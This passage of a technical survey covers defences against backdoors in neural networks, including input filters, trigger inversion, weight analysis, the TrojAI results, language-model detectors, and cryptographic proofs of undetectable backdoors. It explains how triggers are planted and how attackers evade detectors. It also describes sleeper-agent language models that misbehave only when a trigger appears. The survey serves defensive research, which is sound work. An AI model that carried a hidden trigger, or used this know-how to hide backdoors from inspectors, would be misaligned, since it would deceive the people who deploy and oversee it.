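STRIP relies on the trigger working in almost any image. Gao and colleagues also tested a trigger that worked on only seven of CIFAR-10's ten classes. They found that the entropies of clean and triggered images still differed, but concluded that a defender with only clean examples probably could not use the difference. Triggers specific to one image should cause similar trouble, since blending changes the image.

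### Later input filters

Several later methods disturb the input or the model in other ways. SCALE-UP multiplies the brightness of the pixels and checks whether the prediction stays the same. TeCo applies noise, blur and compression, and checks whether the model responds to them inconsistently. IBD-PSC amplifies activations inside the network instead, because a pixel can't exceed its maximum brightness. TED measures at each layer how close an input is to clean examples of its predicted label. A triggered image tends to start among examples of its true class and move towards the target class in later layers.

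*TED++* (Le, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that TED performed poorly with fewer than 100 clean examples on CIFAR-10. An activation vector can lie far from all the clean examples and still have one of them as its nearest neighbour. TED++ also estimates how far clean examples normally spread and gives any vector outside that range the worst possible rank. Le, Zhang and colleagues report almost perfect detection with five clean examples per class. Unlike STRIP, TED++ needs access to the model's inner layers.

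Comparisons from 2026 show that detection results depend heavily on the type of data and trigger. Most report AUROC, the probability that a detector rates a random triggered input as more suspicious than a random clean one. Guessing scores 50%. *STEP* (2026) tests detectors on speaker recognition. STRIP scored almost 100% on two triggers that add a sound to the recording. SCALE-UP scored 50% on all seven attacks, apparently because making a recording louder does not strengthen the trigger the way brightening an image does. STEP's own detector averaged 97.9%.

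STRIP did less well outside classification. *When the World Lies* (2026) applies it to models that predict how an environment will change so that a controller can plan its actions. STRIP perfectly separated clean inputs from those with a patch, but scored only 72% on a trigger added across the image, because blending weakened the trigger. It was also too slow for real-time control because it needed eight blends per step. In *Poisoning the Pixels* (2026), which studies models that label every pixel of an image, entropy could not reliably separate clean images from triggered ones.

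*IDEA* (2026) tests backdoor detectors on agents that operate a computer through its screen. With the threshold set for a 1% false positive rate, STRIP caught 93.7% of steps with a patch trigger but at most 16.9% of steps with any other kind. SCALE-UP flagged no steps. Users can't know in advance which kind of trigger an attacker has chosen, so STRIP's high detection rate on patch triggers gives them little assurance.

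### Why most alarms are false

As with trapdoor detectors, even a filter that suits the trigger will raise mostly false alarms if attacks are rare. Suppose one input in 10,000 contains the trigger and the filter wrongly flags 1% of normal inputs. Among a million inputs, 100 contain the trigger and 999,900 do not. A filter that catches 93.7% of triggered inputs raises about 94 correct alarms and 9,999 false ones, so the share of alarms that are correct is

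$$\frac{94}{94+9{,}999}\approx 0.9\%$$

Catching all 100 would raise the share of correct alarms to only 1%. For half the alarms to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.01%.

Tests with a few thousand clean inputs can't establish such a low rate. In several of their experiments, Gao and colleagues could set a threshold that perfectly separated 2,000 clean images from 2,000 triggered ones. But a filter with a true false positive rate of 0.15% has about a 5% chance of flagging none of 2,000 clean images, and it would still raise 15 false alarms for every triggered input. Choosing the threshold after seeing the test images also makes the result look better than it would on new ones.

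False positives matter less in training data, where deleting thousands of clean images may hardly affect accuracy.

In a running system, alarms may be more useful when counted by label than when examined one at a time, because a backdoor with a single target label adds alarms only for that label. If false alarms are spread evenly across 1,000 labels, a million inputs would produce about 104 alarms for the target label and about ten for each of the others. With only ten labels, the target would have about 1,094 alarms and the others about 1,000 each, and ordinary differences between labels could easily hide the excess.

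## Detecting backdoors in a finished model

Users can inspect a finished network for backdoors before using it, even without its training data. Trigger inversion runs the network and searches for a small input pattern that forces it to output one particular label. Weight analysis looks for statistical traces of a backdoor in the parameters, without running the network.

### Searching for the trigger

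*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019), the best-known inversion method, measures the smallest change that makes a model assign a given label to every image. It does this for each label and checks whether any label's change is abnormally small, which is a sign of a backdoor. For example, it usually takes a large change to make an ordinary digit classifier label every image 7. But if an attacker has trained the classifier to output 7 whenever a small white square appears, adding the square is enough, so the smallest change that works on every image can be no larger than the square.

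For a label $y_t$, they search for a pattern $p$ and a mask $m$, which sets where and how strongly the pattern covers the original pixels:

$$\min_{m,\,p}\;\sum_x L\big(f_\theta(x\odot(1-m)+p\odot m),\;y_t\big)+\lambda\,|m|$$

The first term is small when the network assigns the label $y_t$ to the altered images. The second, $|m|$, is the sum of the mask's values, roughly the number of pixels the pattern replaces. Wang and colleagues adjust $\lambda$ during the search so that the pattern makes the network assign $y_t$ to more than 99% of the clean images. The network's parameters stay fixed. The defender needs the network and some correctly labelled clean images, but no poisoned ones.

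The search gives one pattern size per label. Suppose a network with ten labels gives the sizes 25, 90, 95, 98, 100, 100, 102, 105, 108 and 110. The median is 100. The distances from it are 75, 10, 5, 2, 0, 0, 2, 5, 8 and 10, and their median is 5. Multiplying this by 1.4826 puts it on the same scale as a standard deviation, if the sizes follow a bell curve. The smallest pattern's score is therefore

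$$\frac{|25-100|}{1.4826\times 5}\approx 10.1$$

The threshold is 2, so the defender flags that label. The next smallest pattern, of size 90, scores only 1.3. Medians matter because one extreme value hardly moves them, whereas it would inflate an ordinary standard deviation and so look less unusual.

Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored networks. They made four with the BadNets method, using a white square that covered about 1% of the image. Another group made the other two by retuning particular neurons. All six scored above 3, and the matching clean networks all scored below 2. Two of the backdoored networks came from the same original, so there were only five clean networks. Even with no false alarms among those five, the true false positive rate could still be as high as 45%.

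In one backdoored face-recognition network with 1,283 labels, the test also flagged 23 labels that had no backdoor. Wang and colleagues say a label that scores above 2 has a more than 95% probability of being an outlier. But about 2.3% of the values in a bell curve lie more than two standard deviations below the mean, which would be 29 of 1,283 labels. A network with many labels can therefore produce false alarms even when nothing is unusual about it.

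The pattern that the search finds may differ from the attacker's trigger. In the digit network, the trigger covered 16 pixels, and the recovered pattern had a size of 12 and lay in the same corner. In one of the networks with retuned neurons, the trigger covered 3,481 pixels, while the recovered pattern had a size of 311 and lay elsewhere in the image, but it still forced the target label. Wang and colleagues suggest that retuning a few neurons also affected others, so that many patterns could set off the backdoor.

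### When no label stands out

The outlier test compares labels with one another, so it assumes that most of them are clean. In the ten-label example, if the attacker plants three more backdoors, the pattern sizes might become 25, 25, 25, 25, 100, 100, 102, 105, 108 and 110. The median is still 100, but the median distance from it rises to 9, and each small pattern's score falls to 5.6. If a fifth backdoor changes one of the 100s to 25, the median drops to 62.5, the median distance rises to 37.5, and each small pattern's score falls to 0.7, so the test finds no outliers even though half the labels have backdoors.

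Real networks can reach this point sooner, because pattern sizes vary more among their clean labels. On German traffic signs, detection became unreliable once more than eight of the 43 labels had backdoors. On MNIST, the test still worked with backdoors in up to three of the ten labels. Shan and colleagues used the same weakness to hide their trapdoors from Neural Cleanse, by giving every label a trapdoor.

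On the traffic-sign network, the search still found a smaller pattern for every label with a backdoor than for any clean label, and the recovered patterns looked like the real triggers. A person who examined them might have noticed the backdoors that the outlier test missed.

A large trigger also weakens the test, because the pattern found for the backdoored label may be no smaller than a clean label's. This happened with traffic signs when the trigger grew beyond 14 by 14 pixels, about a fifth of the image. If a trigger works only on one class, such as stop signs, the defender has to search every pair of original and target labels, which for 43 labels means 1,806 searches instead of 43. When the trigger differs for each image, as in Nguyen and Tran's attack, there may be no single pattern to find.

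Even the basic search is slow. On the network with 1,283 labels, it took 14.6 seconds per label, or 5.2 hours in total, and Wang and colleagues estimated up to 17 days for larger networks. They cut the 5.2 hours to 1.3 by stopping each search early and finishing only the most suspicious labels, plus a random sample for comparison. A later method from Purdue University, which Reese and colleagues describe in their report on the TrojAI programme, repeatedly chooses which label to work on next, favouring those whose patterns are small or shrinking fast. It sometimes picks others at random because the real target can look unpromising at first. It cut scanning time by 62% to 99% compared with earlier methods.

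### Signs in the weights

Weight analysis avoids these searches, but it usually needs reference models, some clean and some with backdoors. The defender computes the same statistics for each model, such as the smallest, largest and average weight in every layer. These may also include singular values, which measure how strongly a layer's weight matrix stretches its input in different directions. A classifier then learns to distinguish clean models from backdoored ones using these statistics, and can classify a new model almost at once.

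One TrojAI team used the weights themselves. If $T$ is the list of a model's weights, the estimated probability that it has a backdoor is

$$\hat y=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w^\top T+b)}}$$

where training on the reference models sets $w$ and $b$. A network can have millions of weights and the team had only a few hundred models, so it kept the 1,000 weights that best separated the two groups.

This method compares weights by position, which can be arbitrary. Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their connections, changes the order of the network's weights but not its outputs. The neurons of networks trained from different random starting points therefore don't line up. To address this, the team sorted the weights within each layer by value. For digit classifiers, this raised the AUROC for telling backdoored models from clean ones from 54% to 87%. When the models came from already trained networks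 and their neurons still lined up, sorting discarded useful information, and the AUROC for one such group fell from 100% to 80%.

A team at the University of California, San Diego found that the last-layer weights leading to a backdoor's target label tend to have an unusually large sum, because the backdoor makes the network assign that label to a much wider range of activation vectors. An outlier test that compares these sums across labels in a single model can reveal the target, although reference models still help to set the threshold.

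Detection became less accurate as models grew, even with the same dataset and type of trigger. Reese and colleagues explain that a large network can hold a backdoor in tiny changes to many weights, while a small one needs larger changes to fewer weights. They caution that their comparison mixed architectures and that larger models also require more reference models. If the explanation is right, the spare capacity that protects clean accuracy also makes a backdoor harder to detect by analyzing weights.

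### Hidden tests in the TrojAI programme

TrojAI tested backdoor detectors on models that the detectors' designers had never seen. Its test teams built 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors. The models ranged from networks with a few small layers to language models with nine billion parameters. Testing began with image classification in 2020 and later covered text, object detection, reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error), cybersecurity and language models.

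In each round, teams used public models to develop their detectors, then submitted them to NIST, which ran them offline on a hidden test set. Teams could resubmit about every 12 hours, so they might have tuned their detectors to the hidden models by trial and error. To check for this, the testers kept another set in reserve. In the image round they examined, detectors often did better on the public models than on the hidden ones, but not noticeably better on the test set than on the reserve set.

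The report's chapters on the two approaches give these best AUROC figures, in per cent, for rounds from 2022 onwards:

| Round | Models in hidden test set | Inversion chapter | Weight-analysis chapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three text tasks, January 2022 | 420 | 92 | 77 |
| Object detection, August 2022 | 144 | 96 | 96 |
| Image classification, September 2022 | 216 | 86 | 99 |
| PDF malware, December 2022 | 120 | – | 99 |
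| Object detection, February 2023 | 185 | 93 | 75 |
| Lava world, July 2023 | 238 | 100 | 100 |
| Question answering, August 2023 | 240 | – | 97 |
| Randomised lava world, August 2023 | 296 | 100 | 95 |
| Android malware, November 2023 | 120 | 99 | 99 |
| Network traffic, February 2024 | 48 | 71 | 72 |
| Language models, April 2024 | 12 | 100 | – |

Some of the weight-analysis figures may come from public models that the teams held out, and each figure is the best result from several versions, so small differences between them mean little.

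Reese and colleagues conclude that inversion was arguably the most successful approach, especially as models grew, and that weight analysis weakened considerably on large, complex networks. The table supports this only in part. Of the eight rounds with figures for both methods, inversion was far ahead in two and weight analysis in one. The inversion chapter also includes methods that don't reconstruct a trigger, such as the detector for the lava worlds, which measured how strongly each part of the scene affected the program's decisions. A program with a backdoor might treat lava as harmless.

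The two object-detection rounds show that weight analysis depends heavily on suitable reference models. The August 2022 round used one dataset and two architectures, and inversion and weight analysis both scored 96%. The February 2023 round used several datasets and more architectures. Inversion still scored 93%, but the best weight analysis fell to 75%, and the method based on individual weights did little better than chance. Inversion had needed a good deal of work because existing scanners took about 50 hours per object-detection model, and the time limit in the August 2022 round was ten minutes. The Purdue team cut the time to a few hundred seconds by concentrating on the most promising parts of each image.

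Detectors also transferred poorly from one kind of data to another, and teams had to rework them substantially for each new field. Even within image classification, one team's detector did well in the December 2020 round but poorly on models from the rounds before and after it. One exception was the lava-world detector, which scored 98% on the randomised version without adjustment.

A detector with a good AUROC may not give a usable answer about a single model. TrojAI first scored detectors by cross-entropy, the average of $-\ln q$, where $q$ is the probability that the detector gave to the correct answer. Lower is better, and a detector that always answers 50% scores 0.69. In one early round, a detector had an AUROC of 71% but a cross-entropy of 6.19, because it often gave high probabilities to wrong answers. For the December 2020 round, the testers combined 17 detectors from three teams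 and reached a cross-entropy of 0.148, about 0.08 lower than with the best single team's detectors.

Backdoors are probably much rarer among the models people download than in a test where half the models have one, so most alarms could be false, as with input filters. A false alarm is expensive if the owner has to discard the model, and Reese and colleagues consider complete removal of a backdoor an unsolved problem.

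### Weaknesses that nobody planted

False positives were a problem throughout the programme. Some were ordinary classification errors that detectors flagged as backdoors. Others may have come from shortcuts that models learned by accident, which the report calls "natural Trojans". Reese and colleagues give the example of a classifier for aerial photographs that learns to associate football pitches with schools. An army that knew this could disguise a base as a school by building a pitch on it.

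The testers looked for such models among the clean ones that at least half of the teams' best detectors had misclassified. These misclassified models made up 4% to 14% of the clean models in most of the first 12 rounds. They tended to have had more training against adversarial examples, and in one text round half of them had been trained on the same collection of grocery reviews. Neither pattern held in every round. The testers also didn't establish whether these models had exploitable weaknesses or were just unlike the models the detectors had been trained on.

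A more direct experiment used the traffic-sign models from September 2022. The testers searched clean and backdoored models for patches that changed the predicted label, trying several sizes on the sign and in the background. In backdoored models, some small patches on the sign changed the label more than 80% of the time. When the original sign was one the attacker had targeted, 73% of these strong patches produced the same wrong label as the planted trigger, so the search had in effect rediscovered the backdoor. When the testers excluded such patches, clean and backdoored models were about equally vulnerable.

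They concluded that natural weaknesses were generally less severe than planted triggers, which worked almost every time, and that these weaknesses didn't appear to distort the programme's scores. This conclusion is milder than the report's summary, which says natural Trojans blur the line between a flawed model and an attacked one. Tao and colleagues, by contrast, found a natural patch that worked on most images. The results may differ because the TrojAI models had some protection against adversarial examples.

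The testers also tried to measure natural weaknesses without using patches. They trained a classifier on satellite images and compared its error rates, $p$ and $p'$, on $n$ images with some property and $n'$ without it:

$$z=\frac{p-p'}{\sqrt{p^*(1-p^*)\left(\frac1n+\frac1{n'}\right)}}$$

Here $p^*$ is the error rate on all the images combined. For military facilities, the score was −14.3 when the testers compared images taken between 8 and 9 in the morning with the rest. But a large sample can push the score far from zero even when the weakness is small. With 10,000 images on each side, error rates of 33% and 31% give a score of 3. The testers also reported the most extreme score from many time windows, which makes large values more likely.

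A detector that flags a natural weakness has not found tampering, but it may have found something an attacker could exploit. Wang and colleagues defend the 23 extra labels their method flagged as useful warnings, because it was easier to make the model output those labels than the others.

The Purdue team tried to separate planted triggers from natural ones. Their method first finds the neurons that distinguish two classes by exchanging activations between the classes until the network swaps its answers. If a suspicious pattern works through many of the same neurons, the method treats it as natural. Adding this check to Neural Cleanse improved its accuracy by 25%. The check presumably works less well when an attacker chooses a trigger that resembles a real feature of the target class.

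Weak backdoors are also hard to tell apart from natural weaknesses. Neural Cleanse looks for a pattern that works on 99% of images. If the attacker's trigger works on only 30%, the search has to add other changes to reach 99%, and the resulting pattern may be as large as the one it finds for a clean label. In object detection, the Purdue team's search sometimes recovered patterns that worked only 50% to 70% of the time, while ordinary networks can contain patches that work more than half the time. TrojAI's high scores for images come from triggers designed to be almost perfectly reliable, so the scores probably overstate how well the same detectors would find weaker triggers. An unreliable trigger can still be dangerous. Reese and colleagues cite a benchmark in which backdoors with low success rates made language models much easier to jailbreak.

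### From pixels to words

Inversion is harder for text because a search can make a pixel slightly brighter but can't change a word slightly. The Purdue team therefore represented an unknown trigger word as a mixture of all the tokens in the model's vocabulary. The share of token $i$ is

$$w_i=\frac{e^{u_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{u_j/\tau}}$$

where the search adjusts the numbers $u_i$, and the temperature $\tau$ controls how evenly the shares are spread. With two tokens and $u=(1,0)$, a temperature of 1 gives shares of 73% and 27%, while a temperature of 0.1 gives the first token more than 99.99%. A mixture isn't a usable trigger, so the search has to end near a single token. If the temperature is low from the start, the search tends to get stuck on the wrong one. The team lowered it gradually instead. On text classifiers from three TrojAI rounds and three other attacks, this detected backdoors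 more accurately than four earlier methods, by up to 43 percentage points.

Another of the team's methods uses a similar mixture to find likely trigger words, then tests whether the classifier reacts unusually strongly to any one of them, so it doesn't need to recover the whole trigger. Its AUROC was about 90% on 3,839 models from TrojAI and two other attacks.

### Models that write text

A backdoor could make a language model produce any text, so a detector can't try each possible output in turn, as it could with a short list of labels. BAIT, the Purdue team's detector for language models, searches for the attacker's output instead of the trigger. When an attacker trains a model to produce a fixed sentence, the model also learns to follow each word of that sentence with the next. Given the first word, it may therefore continue the sentence even without the trigger.

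BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as a possible first word $t_1$. It adds the token to $N$ ordinary prompts $x_i$ and finds the next token with the highest average probability:

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}P(t_{k+1}\mid x_i,\,t_1,\dots,t_k)$$

BAIT then adds that token and repeats the step. Most continuations depend on the prompt, so their average probability soon falls. If the average stays high through a whole sentence, BAIT reports that sentence as a likely backdoor output. In practice, it follows several candidates at each step, because the right token can rank too low when the sample of prompts is small.

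The team tested BAIT on 125 models, including three closed OpenAI models that it had fine-tuned through the company's public interface. The average AUROC was 98%, compared with 61% for five adapted search methods. BAIT also scored 100% in TrojAI's April 2024 round, as did a different method that looks for memorised text. The latter gives a high score to a beginning $x$ and an ending $y$ if the model finds the ending far more likely after that beginning than by itself:

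$$P(x,y)\,\log\frac{P(x,y)}{P(x)\,P(y)}$$

The round had only 12 hidden models. If half had backdoors, a perfect score is compatible with a true miss rate of up to 39%. The attacks also suited BAIT, since each one produced a fixed sentence of 5 to 20 words. Reese and colleagues describe a study in which a model writes insecure code when a prompt mentions a certain year. BAIT would have no fixed sentence to find in such a model. Reese and colleagues call language models a "security crisis" and consider traditional detection methods obsolete for these models, despite the perfect scores.

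Microsoft's *Trigger in the Haystack* scanner also relies on memorisation, but it tries to recover the trigger. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), it extracts memorised poisoned examples from the model, looks for strings that recur in them, and ranks these as possible triggers by their effect on the model's output and attention (how much weight the model gives each token). It detected 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. With only 13 clean models tested, the true false positive rate could still be as high as about 21%. The scanner may also miss triggers that vary or depend on context, especially if the attacker has trained the model to ignore inputs that almost match the trigger.

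It is unclear how exact a recovered trigger has to be. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the planted trigger also produced harmful answers, and that the trigger's position in the prompt hardly mattered. In such a case, a search could succeed with an approximate match. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) found the opposite in a model based on Llama-2-7B that repeats a hateful sentence when a prompt begins with the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars. The paper's method ranked a group of similar phrases first, including "you are now deployed", but none of them set off the backdoor. They would give an inspector a strong clue about the trigger's subject but would not demonstrate that the backdoor exists.

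### Probes on inner activations

A probe is a simple classifier that takes a model's activation vectors on a prompt as input. One basic version scores a prompt by $v\cdot a$, where $a$ is the prompt's activation vector and the direction $v$ is the difference between the average activation vectors for two contrasting sets of prompts.

Researchers have tested linear probes on "sleeper agents", language models trained to behave well until a trigger appears. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites an AUROC above 99% for detecting that such a model was about to misbehave. Some of the probes used generic pairs of contrasting prompts that contained no information about the trigger, so a defender could build one without knowing the trigger. But a probe can detect the hidden behaviour only when a prompt sets it off, so it is more useful for monitoring a running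 model than for establishing beforehand that the model is safe. The tests also used models that researchers had built for the purpose, and other backdoors may be harder for probes to detect.

*LLM Forensics* (2026) examined what such a trace consists of in models with one billion and eight billion parameters, where fixed triggers switched the output from English to French or German. The study used sparse autoencoders, which break an activation vector down into a small number of features chosen from a large set. Some features separated prompts with the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly, but features that detected the trigger did not necessarily control the response. Switching off certain features in the residual stream, the running total that each layer reads and adds to, could suppress the foreign-language output, and activating some features could produce it without any trigger.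 The researchers could find these features because they already had prompts containing the trigger, which someone inspecting an unknown model would not have.

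## Whether a backdoor can be made undetectable

When a detector misses a backdoor, a better detector might still find it, so tests of existing detectors can't show whether detection is possible. Cryptographers have therefore asked whether an attacker could plant a backdoor that no efficient test would reveal. An attacker can do this in some restricted kinds of network, provided that certain mathematical problems are as hard as most cryptographers believe.

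### Tests and testers

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, gave the first formal definition of an undetectable backdoor. In their example, a bank pays an outside firm to train a classifier for loan applications. The firm could plant a backdoor and then charge applicants to learn which tiny change to their details, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested, guarantees approval.

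The definition compares two ways of training. Honest training returns a classifier $h$. Dishonest training returns a classifier $\tilde h$ and a secret key, which lets its holder change an input slightly so that the classifier changes its answer. A test $A$ is any program that examines a classifier and outputs 1 if it judges that there is a backdoor. Its advantage is

$$\mathrm{Adv}(A)=\big|\Pr[A(\tilde h)=1]-\Pr[A(h)=1]\big|$$

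A test's advantage is 0 if it does no better than guessing and 1 if it is perfect. The backdoor is undetectable if every efficient test has a negligible advantage. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size $n$, and its advantage is negligible if it shrinks faster than $1/n^c$ for every fixed $c$.

Whether a backdoor is undetectable also depends on what the tester can see. A customer who uses a model through a website can only send it inputs and read the outputs, which cryptographers call black-box access. Someone who downloads the model can read every parameter, which is white-box access. A backdoor that is undetectable with black-box access may be obvious with white-box access.

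### What this implies for clean accuracy

Measuring clean accuracy is itself an efficient test. Suppose honest training reliably gives an accuracy of 95% and dishonest training gives 93%. A tester could run a model on 10,000 labelled examples and suspect a backdoor if it scores below 94%. The standard error is about a quarter of a point, so both kinds of model would be about four standard errors from the threshold, and the test would almost always tell them apart, making the backdoor detectable.

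An undetectable backdoor must leave clean accuracy essentially unchanged. The number of examples needed to detect a gap $g$ in clean accuracy between the backdoored network and a clean one grows only as $1/g^2$, so an efficient tester can detect any gap that isn't negligible. This test doesn't use the network's parameters, so the conclusion holds whether or not the tester has access to them.

It also covers anything else a tester can measure efficiently, including accuracy on a single class, such as the speed-limit signs in the BadNets experiment.

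A backdoor that preserves clean accuracy can still be detectable. An architectural backdoor can preserve it perfectly, but anyone who recognises the extra operations can find the backdoor in the network's definition.

### What cryptographers have proved

Goldwasser and colleagues' most general theorem applies to any classifier, but only when testers have black-box access, meaning they can run the model but not inspect its internals. The backdoor uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check, and it responds only to inputs that carry a valid signature. Without the key, nobody can efficiently find even one input on which the backdoored model and the original differ, so an ordinary test set won't contain one. The theorem assumes only that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, an assumption most of cryptography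 depends on. Someone who can inspect the model may find the signature checker, which Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide.

They also proved white-box undetectability for two types of network with a single hidden layer, whose weights are random numbers that training never changes. The attacker runs the honest algorithm on the honest data and tampers only with those random numbers. For networks that use cosines, detecting the tampering would require solving problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Encryption designed to resist quantum computers is based on the same kind of problem. For networks that use ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero, detecting it would require solving sparse PCA, which means deciding whether a collection of random vectors varies unusually strongly in one hidden direction that involves only a few coordinates.

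A practical weakness of these white-box backdoors is that the trigger is the same fixed vector for every input, so anyone who sees an input before and after the change can recover the trigger by subtraction and reuse it. The key may also give its holder little advantage. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that in the cosine construction, someone without the key can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples than the key provides.

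The proofs also provide little evidence about ordinary deep networks, whose training changes the weights of every layer. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether their white-box backdoors would survive such training. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) covers a wider range of networks by assuming that the honest developer also obfuscates the model, using a technique that prevents any efficient test from distinguishing programs with the same behaviour. That technique is still far too slow to use in practice.

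A different construction, by Bogdanov and colleagues, works for deep networks under three conditions. The first layer must be a fixed random matrix that compresses $n$ input numbers into $m$, the later layers must not magnify or shrink differences too much, and the inputs must be whole numbers in a limited range, such as pixel values. Adding the secret vector $z$ to an input changes the input substantially but leaves the output almost the same. An attacker could use this to make a system treat two different images as a match, but not to force a label of their choice.

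No test can reliably detect this backdoor, even with unlimited computing power, because honestly trained networks of this type also contain such vectors. The dishonest trainer differs only in knowing one, so any evidence of wrongdoing must come from outside the model.

The proof limits any test's advantage to $\varepsilon$, which is about $\sqrt{m/n}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. Bogdanov and colleagues note that if the honest model is 99% accurate, the backdoored one is at least $99\%-\varepsilon$ accurate. But if the first layer compresses 10,000 numbers into 100, $\varepsilon$ is about 0.1, so the theorem alone would allow accuracy to fall by about ten percentage points.

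| Work | Models covered | Tester's access | Main assumption for undetectability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues | Any classifier | Queries only | One-way functions exist |
| Goldwasser and colleagues | One hidden layer of random cosine features | All parameters and training data | Lattice problems are hard |
| Goldwasser and colleagues | One hidden layer of random ReLU features | All parameters and training data | Sparse PCA is hard |
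| *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* | Obfuscated networks | All parameters | One-way functions and secure obfuscation exist |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | Deep networks that meet the three conditions | All parameters, with unlimited computing power | None, but $\varepsilon$ may not be small |

### Attackers who can only poison data

All these attackers control the training program's random numbers, the parameters or the code. An attacker who can only supply poisoned examples can make much less use of cryptography. Kaneko (2026) proved in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that if a model learns the rule for recognising triggers only from the labels of its training examples, a defender can reconstruct the rule with no more examples than the attacker used.

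If 500 labelled examples are enough to teach the model which inputs contain the trigger, a defender with 500 examples of the same kind can run the same training and get a model that recognises the same triggers. If no efficient program can learn to recognise the trigger from examples, the attacker's own training can't teach it to the model either.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using two rules that each depended on a secret key. When the key was a single position in the text, the attack and the reconstruction began to succeed together. With the other rule, recovering it amounted to solving a hard cryptographic problem, and neither the attack nor the reconstruction rose above chance.

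This helps a defender who has already collected triggered inputs, perhaps after an attack. It helps a customer inspecting a new model much less, because the customer has no such inputs. It also does not settle whether a test could detect the backdoor, since reconstructing a trigger rule is a different problem from noticing that one exists.

### Sparse Backdoor

Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, tried to extend white-box undetectability to standard image classifiers. Their attack, Sparse Backdoor, alters weights in the final layers of a trained network and covers the alteration with random noise. They tested it on CIFAR-10, photographs of house numbers and German traffic signs. These are averages over ten seeds, in per cent:

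| Dataset | Network | Accuracy, untouched | Accuracy, noise only | Accuracy, backdoored | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Small convolutional network | 80.2 | 80.0 | 74.1 | 99.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 86.8 | 86.8 | 78.3 | 93.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | Vision transformer | 97.5 | 97.5 | 97.3 | 99.6 |
| House numbers | Small convolutional network | 91.1 | 90.9 | 85.2 | 75.5 |
| House numbers | ResNet-18 | 94.3 | 94.3 | 85.2 | 80.4 |
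| House numbers | Vision transformer | 96.9 | 96.9 | 95.5 | 95.5 |
| Traffic signs | Small convolutional network | 88.7 | 88.6 | 80.8 | 75.0 |
| Traffic signs | ResNet-18 | 94.4 | 94.4 | 87.4 | 60.8 |
| Traffic signs | Vision transformer | 98.0 | 98.0 | 97.6 | 70.8 |

The vision transformers lost 0.2 to 1.4 points of clean accuracy, while the other networks lost 5.9 to 9.1. On traffic signs, the attack's success varied widely between seeds, with standard deviations of 24 to 29 points. Some of the success on house numbers wasn't due to the backdoor, because the untouched small network already gave the target label to 28.6% of the images with the trigger.

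Choudhary and colleagues proved that if sparse PCA is computationally hard, then as the layers become wider, no efficient test can distinguish a backdoored model from the same model with only the noise added. They count the noise-only model as clean because its answers almost always match the original model's. In their tests, the answers matched on between 97.2% and nearly 100% of images.

Clean accuracy is a good test of this claim, and the convolutional networks fail it. On traffic signs, the noise-only ResNet-18 models averaged 94.4% accuracy (standard deviation 0.5 points), and the backdoored ones averaged 87.4% (standard deviation 3.3 points). If both sets follow a bell curve, a tester who flagged every model below 92.5% would catch about 94% of the backdoored models and wrongly flag almost none of the others. The three published detectors that Choudhary and colleagues tried had an average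 advantage of 0.12. The accuracy gap is much smaller for the vision transformers, so this test would be far less useful for them.

The theorem doesn't rule out such a test because the experiments are far from the conditions it describes. It requires the ratio $\theta$ of the backdoor signal's variance to the noise variance to satisfy

$$\theta = o\!\left(k\sqrt{\frac{\ln d}{t}}\right)$$

where $d$ is the layer's input width, $k$ is the number of coordinates in the hidden direction and $t$ is the number of altered weight columns. The notation $o(\cdot)$ means that $\theta$ must become vanishingly small compared with the expression in brackets as $d$ grows. For ResNet-18, with $d=512$, $k=22$ and $t=10$, that expression is about 17. The values of $\theta$ in the experiments were between about 9,200 and 25,600.

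Choudhary and colleagues reply that $\theta/k$ did not systematically increase with width across their three architectures, which is compatible with the theorem. But three widths can't confirm a condition about ever wider layers, and the signal in these networks was hardly hidden. At a ratio of 9,200, about 95% of the average squared change to an altered column lies along a single direction. The theorem allows the tester to know the original weights, so the tester could subtract them and see that the changes were nearly parallel.

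Even where the condition holds, the theorem guarantees only that the advantage shrinks to zero, without giving a rate. An advantage of $1/\ln d$ would meet this guarantee, but it is still 0.16 at a width of 512. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* notes the same weakness in the 2022 result for ReLU networks, which also relies on sparse PCA.

That paper also objects that Sparse Backdoor's proof relies on ReLU, which many modern networks have replaced, and that ordinary training doesn't produce the noise-only model used for comparison. Choudhary and colleagues answer that any sound detector must accept a model that behaves like a clean one, however it was made. But if a test could recognise the added noise, a cautious buyer could reject both the backdoored and noise-only models and lose little, since few honest developers would have a reason to add it. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent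 Space* avoids added noise by strengthening directions that the network has already learned, but its undetectability is a conjecture.

Fine-tuning can also reverse most of the drop in clean accuracy that might reveal a backdoor, while leaving the backdoor in place. One pass over about 500 clean images raised the small network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 74.1% to 79.1%, close to the original 80.2%. After 20 passes, the trigger still worked more than 99% of the time. On traffic signs, however, 20 passes cut the attack's success rate on the same network from 75.0% to 4.9%.

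### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender may be able to remove a backdoor without knowing whether one exists. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare this to washing hands, which removes germs nobody can see and does no harm if there are none.

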